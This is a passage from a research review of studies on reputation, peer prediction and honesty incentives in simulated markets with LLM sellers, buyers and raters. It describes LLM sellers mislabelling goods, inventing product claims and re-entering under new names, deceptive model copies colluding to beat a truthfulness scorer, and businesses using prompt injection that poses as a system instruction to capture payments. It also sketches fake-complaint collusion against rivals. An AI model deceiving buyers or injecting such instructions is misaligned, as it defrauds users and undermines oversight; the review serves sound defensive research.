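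Zhang, Pang and colleagues studied a related problem, in which people paid to label data secretly copy answers from an LLM. The copied answers match each other so well that ordinary peer prediction rewards them. They ask an LLM the same questions and compare raters only on questions where the LLM gave the same answer. Raters who copied that LLM then agree just as often on different questions as on the same one, so they earn nothing. Raters who noticed something the LLM missed can still earn points.

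In their tests on two datasets, this method was the most reliable of those they compared. It worked best when the checker used the same LLM as the cheats. However, they assumed that human judgment is the standard and that the LLM adds nothing of value. If all the raters in a registry are LLM agents, the method would not reward an agent that only repeats the popular model's verdict, even when that verdict is correct.

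### Peer prediction with language models

Two research groups have applied peer prediction to language models, with encouraging results. Chen and colleagues used raters built on different models and fed the raters' majority verdict back to the model answering the questions. They report that this raised factual accuracy by more than 10% over existing methods on several question-answering tests. Using different models ensures that no rater is an exact copy of another, but Kohli's results suggest they would still share many errors.

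*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) scores one model's answer by how much it helps a separate "expert" model predict another model's answer. The expert doesn't have to know the right answer. If it gives the second model's answer a probability of 10% before reading the first model's answer and 20% after, the first model earns log 2, or about 0.69 points.

Qiu and colleagues trained a model with eight billion parameters to give deceptive answers, then retrained it using these scores. Retraining restored most of its lost accuracy, even though the expert was about 60 times smaller. Asking a small model to judge the answers directly worked less well, and its verdicts were worse than random guesses when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times larger than the judge.

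Other tests support the worry about shared errors. Qiu and colleagues had four copies of a Llama model answer questions and instructed some of them to deceive. A single deceptive copy scored lower than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive copies scored higher with a 7-billion-parameter expert. With a much smaller expert, the honest copies still scored higher when two were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were. Their proof that honesty is the best strategy covers a single model lying alone, but not a group lying together.

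The scores also depended heavily on the expert and the subject. Their correlation with correctness was 0.19 with a small expert and −0.16 with a large one, so wrong answers tended to score higher with the large expert. The correlation between score and accuracy was 0.80 across mathematical topics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The results outside mathematics are a poor sign for translation, where quality is partly a matter of judgement.

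A registry would therefore need some evidence from outside the raters' models. For example, it could occasionally give raters translations in which a human translator has planted errors, and record which raters find them. Copies that share a blind spot would all fail the same test, however well they agree with each other.

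## Simulated markets with LLM sellers and buyers

Even with ratings available, a delegator can end up with a bad provider for three reasons. The score may be wrong because raters lied or were too kind. The score may be right, but the delegator's model gives it too little weight. Or the model may treat a claim in the provider's own description, such as "rated #1 by 50,000 clients", as a real score. A better scoring formula helps only with the first problem.

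Several research groups have built simulated markets where these failures can occur, with LLM agents as sellers, buyers or both.

### Sellers that could lie about quality

The market in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* had ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, and lasted ten rounds. The researchers ran it five times under each set of rules. Each round, every seller chose how many goods to make, their true quality and the quality to advertise. Prices depended only on the advertised quality.

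| Quality | Cost to make | Price | Value to the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | $4 | $8 | $12 |
| Low | $2 | $3 | $4 |

An honest sale of a high-quality good earned the seller $4. Selling a low-quality good as high-quality earned the seller $6, and the buyer lost $4. Buyers saw the advertised quality and the seller's counts of thumbs up and thumbs down. They learned the true quality after paying and then left a rating.

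When ratings were the only safeguard, sellers mislabelled 46 of the 357 goods they sold in an average run, or about one in six of the goods they advertised as high quality. Nobody told them to cheat, but their instructions allowed them to advertise any quality and included a calculation of the profit from lying.

The sellers were still far more honest than was profitable. Buyers had enough money to buy every good on offer, and did, so sellers never lost a sale because of a bad rating. A seller could have earned $54 per round by spending its whole $18 budget on nine mislabelled goods, but the average seller earned about $12. The sellers may have believed the statement in the instructions that a higher rating might attract more buyers.

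Sellers could wipe their record and start again, and they did so about 11 times per run, or roughly once each. This gained them nothing, because their old ratings weren't reducing their sales. In interviews, 63% said they would re-enter, but the question asked them to suppose that fraud had already ruined their ratings.

The evidence on reputation milking is less clear. In the interviews, every seller said it would switch to low quality if the current round were the last. When asked whether they would cut prices to build a reputation quickly, a question meant to detect milking, 23% said yes, but sellers in this market couldn't set prices. The sellers' written reasoning turned more towards deception in rounds 8 to 10. However, the number of low-quality goods stayed between 10 and 13 per round after the first, so any late rise in cheating must have come from mislabelling more of them.

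### Did the buyers rate and choose well?

The paper doesn't report how often buyers gave a thumbs down after receiving a mislabelled good, so we can't tell whether the scores were accurate. *What Makes a Sale?* (2026), another simulation of LLM sellers and buyers, shows one way to check buyers' ratings. It gave LLM buyers experiences taken from the text of real product reviews, then compared their star ratings with those left by other real customers. It concludes that LLMs can turn an experience into a realistic rating. But realistic ratings may be as generous as the real customers' ratings, which averaged 4.2 out of 5.

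We also can't tell whether the buyers, who bought everything, ignored the scores. One in six goods labelled "high-quality" was mislabelled, but buying one still gained the buyer about $2.60 on average. A careful buyer would have avoided only the sellers that mislabelled more than half of such goods. To test whether buyers use ratings, the simulation would have to give them too little money to buy everything.

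### Adding a truth warrant

In a second version of the market, sellers could attach a *truth warrant* to a good by staking $8 on the claim that it was high quality. A buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim and received the $8 if it was false.

Suppose buyers challenge a false claim with probability p. A seller that lies under a warrant then expects to earn 6 − 8p dollars, compared with 4 dollars for an honest high-quality sale. Lying is the worse choice if

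6 − 8p < 4, or p > 1/4

So buyers don't have to catch every lie. They also have a good reason to challenge, because a successful challenge earns them $7 after the fee.

| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality goods, labelled honestly | 216 | 365 |
| Low-quality goods, labelled honestly | 95 | 83 |
| Low-quality goods sold as high quality | 46 | 14 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
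| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

Both sides did better with warrants, but apparently no seller was penalized. The 14 mislabelled goods earned their sellers $84, exactly $6 each, the profit on a lie that nobody successfully challenges. Perhaps sellers lied only about goods without a warrant, buyers didn't challenge the lies, or the accounts leave out penalties. The improvement could have come from the threat of a challenge, or just from the longer instructions, which explained to sellers how honest advertising would be profitable under a warrant. A run with the same instructions and no enforcement would separate these two explanations.

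The other runs also make the size of the effect uncertain. The results reported with the interviews show a much higher rate of cheating under ratings alone, at 132 goods or 26% of everything listed. In a further test, sellers could message each other and received bad financial news, such as a loan payment they couldn't afford. Sellers in the ratings-only market then mislabelled 7 to 10 goods per run, fewer than the 14 in the market with warrants but no messages or bad news. The researchers had expected the pressure to encourage fraud. Messaging each other may have made sellers more honest, but no run had messages without the bad news.

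The simulation also made disputes easy to settle, because it had a record of every good's true quality. Outside the simulation, if the importer's translator posts a €500 bond and an expert review costs €200, a challenge is worthwhile only if the importer believes the review has more than a 40% chance of finding the translation faulty.

### A penalty when nobody can check the claim

Marketplaces often can't verify what a seller writes. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, designed a penalty for this situation that uses only buyers' complaints. Each seller has a reputation r between 0 and 1, which it sees as a rating of up to five stars. The reputation recovers a little each round, and the marketplace then subtracts

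c(1 + λr) × (D − τ)

if the complaint rate D is above a tolerated level τ, and nothing otherwise. The number c sets the overall strength of the penalty, and λ makes it heavier for sellers with a good reputation.

Some satisfied buyers complain by mistake, so a marketplace that punished every complaint would hurt honest sellers. Let e be the chance that a satisfied buyer complains and d the chance that a misled one does. If a seller misleads a share h of its buyers, its expected complaint rate is

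D = dh + e(1 − h)

The marketplace sets τ at (1 + m)e, slightly above the rate an honest seller would get. A seller loses reputation only if D is greater than τ, which rearranges to

h > me / (d − e)

Suppose 5% of satisfied buyers complain and the marketplace tolerates a complaint rate of 7.5%, so m is 0.5. If 30% of misled buyers complain, a seller can mislead up to one buyer in ten before its reputation starts to fall.

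Since h can't exceed 1, the penalty can work only if d > (1 + m)e. In the example, at least 7.5% of misled buyers must complain. If only 7% do, a seller can mislead everyone and keep its five stars. This is a serious problem for translation, where clients rarely know when to complain.

The factor λ deals with a related difficulty. Yang and colleagues assume that buyers check a trusted seller's claims less carefully, so fewer of those it misleads will complain. To make a lie equally costly at every reputation, they set

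1 + λ = d for a seller with no stars / d for a seller with five stars

λ is about 3.6, so each complaint above the tolerated level takes 4.6 times as much reputation from a five-star seller as from a seller with no stars. The marketplace can't measure this ratio from complaints and has to assume a value.

A heavier penalty doesn't help if complaints never reach the level that triggers it. If 30% of misled buyers complain about a seller with no stars, the same ratio implies that only 6.5% complain about one with five stars. That is below the tolerated 7.5%, so the most trusted sellers could lie without being penalized. The marketplace could lower the tolerated level for these sellers, but it would then punish a larger number of honest ones.

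The marketplace also has to estimate e. Yang and colleagues suggest estimating it from the sellers with the fewest complaints, assuming that most sellers are nearly honest. But even when their own merchants were instructed to be honest, 63% to 80% of the claims they added under competitive pressure were false. If nearly every seller misleads buyers, even the lowest complaint rates will include complaints about real lies, so the estimate of e will be too high and the marketplace will tolerate too much lying.

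### Whether the merchants stopped inventing claims

Yang and colleagues tested the penalty with 30 LLM merchants that wrote listings for real products over five or six rounds. They ran 30 such markets with each of four models: Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each merchant saw some of its product's true features, its rivals' listings, and its own rating and sales. A simple rule that preferred listings with more attractive features simulated the buyers, and the formula above generated the complaints.

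Honest sellers kept all their sales under the penalty, compared with 96% under a Beta score and 91% under a strong penalty that counted every complaint.

However, the penalty alone barely changed what the merchants wrote. They saw their ratings and sales fall and continued to invent features. They changed only when the researchers followed each fall in reputation with a note that "whatever you CHANGED in your last listing is hurting you" and an instruction to reverse it. Merchants went back to lying once their ratings recovered unless they had a lasting reminder. With the reminder, the share of invented claims fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two open models, and by 17 and 34 points for the two closed ones.

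A neutral note about organisation and wording, given at the same moments, had almost no effect. Explaining in every round how false claims, complaints and sales were linked also did little, and about half the added claims were still false. So the merchants could describe the incentive without acting on it.

Yang and colleagues call the result self-interested honesty, because the merchants lied when lying didn't hurt their sales and stopped when it did. It is at least as plausible that they followed an instruction. The note never mentions honesty, but it specifies exactly what the merchant should undo. Yang and colleagues also report that when a note appeared in every round, merchants became honest even if lying didn't hurt their sales, so a note can be enough to change their behaviour. In an open registry, the marketplace could send such a note, but a merchant's owner could filter it out.

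The researchers also told merchants what level of complaints would be tolerated and asked them to stay just below it. The merchants misjudged this badly, inventing 47% to 77% of their added claims, and lost their reputations. Newer models may judge it better.

### Good scores that buyers underuse

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) gives better evidence of how LLM buyers use ratings. It simulates a used-car market with twelve sellers and twelve buyers over 50 rounds, and each version was run three times. The sellers ran on Gemini 3 Flash, and the buyers on Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT 5.4. One dishonest owner controlled three, six or nine of the sellers and described poor cars as better than they were, using a different writing style for each identity. Buyers saw up to five listings at a time, along with each seller's score, which was the share of positive votes among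 its last ten. When an identity's score fell below 0.3, the owner replaced it with a new one that started at 0.8.

Honest sellers kept nearly perfect scores, while the scores of the dishonest owner's identities fell to between 0.4 and 0.5. Karten and colleagues found, however, that buyers didn't use this difference systematically. With three dishonest identities, the owner took less than 5% of the market's revenue. With nine, it took 10% to 17%, and buyers made about 40% fewer purchases.

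These buyers could avoid dishonest sellers to some extent. In the last case, three quarters of the sellers were dishonest, but they got less than a fifth of the money. It is hard to know how much the ratings helped, because buyers could also compare a car's price with its description. Karten and colleagues also ran the market with hidden ratings but report only the results with visible ones.

Giving buyers more suspicious instructions reduced the dishonest share of revenue by about 30% when the owner had six identities. The instructions were to check each description against the price and the seller's score. But they also listed the usual price for each quality level and included a warning that some sellers lie, so better use of the ratings may explain only part of the improvement.

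The dishonest owner's scores were also too high. Every car it sold was worse than described, so accurate votes would have pushed its scores towards zero. The generous starting score, the new identities or lenient buyers could each explain why they stayed near 0.5. Karten and colleagues don't report how often the owner replaced an identity, but each replacement helped it, because the starting score of 0.8 is much closer to an honest seller's score than 0.4 is.

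How much a buyer cares about ratings also depends on its model. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) had 28 LLMs choose between hotels in 3,600 tasks based on 179 real New York properties. It then estimated how much more each model would pay for a room at about $250 a night if the hotel's review score were one point higher on a ten-point scale.

| Model | Value of one review point |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | $68 |
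| GPT-5.4 | $107 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | $222 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | $500 |
| Phi-4 Mini | $1,071 |

The value of a review point varied about 16-fold among the 20 models with reliable estimates. A hotel that faked one point could charge a client using GPT-5.4 Nano far more for it than a client using GPT-5.4. A delegator that gives scores little weight may miss a warning, but giving them too much weight makes it a better target for forgery. Five other models, all small, chose the first hotel on the list at least 88% of the time, so ratings and prices had little effect on their choices.

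### Taking the first offer

Agents may also ignore ratings because they stop looking too early. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market where customers' agents search for restaurants or building contractors, ask them questions and pay for an offer. The largest version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. The researchers ran each test five times, with models such as GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since replaced.

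In one test, three equally good businesses sent offers at different times. Agents chose the first offer 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business, and rarely chose the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes took the first offer every time. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, but the advantage was smaller in some cases. When GPT-4.1 chose contractors, for example, it took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%.

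The order of the search results had much less effect on the leading models, which chose the three listed businesses about equally often. The problem therefore seems to be that the models accept an early offer without waiting for others. A provider with any rating could profit from this by replying quickly with a poor offer. The importer's software could prevent this by collecting all offers until a deadline and showing them to the model together.

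Kireyev's hotel test gives limited evidence about whether newer models accept the first offer they receive, because it presents all the options at once. GPT-5.4 didn't simply choose the first hotel, but it might still accept the first offer if the others arrived later.

### Text that imitates a score

Bansal and colleagues also let businesses lie in their descriptions. Some claimed awards they hadn't won, such as a Michelin listing. Others invented customer reviews or claimed to be the city's top-rated restaurant with more than 50,000 satisfied customers. Some warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants, and others used prompt injection, adding text that posed as a system instruction to choose them.

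The market had no rating system, so buyers could not check a business's claim to be top-rated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every tactic almost completely. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them too, although strong prompt injection had some effect on Gemini. Fake awards and reviews won extra payments from the smaller models GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B. GPT-4o was also vulnerable to several tactics. Prompt injection often led these three models to send every payment to the dishonest business.

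A later experiment measured the effect of such claims as a price difference. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, showed models two products with the same price, star rating and number of ratings, and added a sentence to one of them, such as one calling it the best seller, "chosen by over 10,000 customers". They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The main results cover 113,472 choices by seven models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude.

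Six of the sentences or wordings the researchers tried each won at least 95% of the choices when prices were equal, but the price increase that cancelled their effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. The strongest was worth about $21 to the seller on a $100 pair of headphones. The researchers also tested Jev, a model that gives a probability for each choice instead of writing text. Most of the sentences had little effect on it, but the strongest claims of popularity still influenced its choices.

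Choosing the more popular of two otherwise equal products is reasonable, but taking the seller's word for which is more popular is a mistake. The star ratings were always equal, so the experiment doesn't show whether a popularity claim can outweigh a worse rating, which would matter more to a delegator.

LLM buyers are just as trusting about ordinary features. In a side test, Yang and colleagues offered them an honest listing and a copy with invented features. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the false listing at least 95% of the time, and Gemma chose it 80% of the time when it contained a single invented feature. The buyers saw no ratings and had no other reason to doubt the seller.

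A registry can make ratings harder to imitate by sending them in a separate field that providers can't edit. The delegator's software could also remove claims about awards and popularity from each provider's description before the model reads it.

### Fake identities, new names and colluding raters

None of these markets included all three of the main attacks on reputation systems, and none included colluding raters.

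| Market | Fake identities | Return under a new name | Colluding raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* | No | Yes | No |
| Yang and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Bansal and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Karten and colleagues | As sellers only | Yes | No |

The invented reviews in Bansal and colleagues' market appeared only in a description and weren't counted in any score. In the used-car market, the dishonest owner controlled sellers but no buyers, so it couldn't vote for itself. Adding fake buyers would make its attack much stronger. A score covers only the last ten votes, so the owner could restore a perfect score by buying from itself ten times, and it would get its money back.

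Yang and colleagues leave colluding merchants to future work. A dishonest seller could easily use their penalty to attack a rival. Suppose a five-star seller has 100 sales and five mistaken complaints. If three fake customers each buy something and complain, the complaint rate rises to 7.8%, just above the tolerated 7.5%. Every further complaint then lowers this seller's reputation 4.6 times as much as it would lower the reputation of a seller with no stars, so false complaints can hurt the best-rated sellers most.
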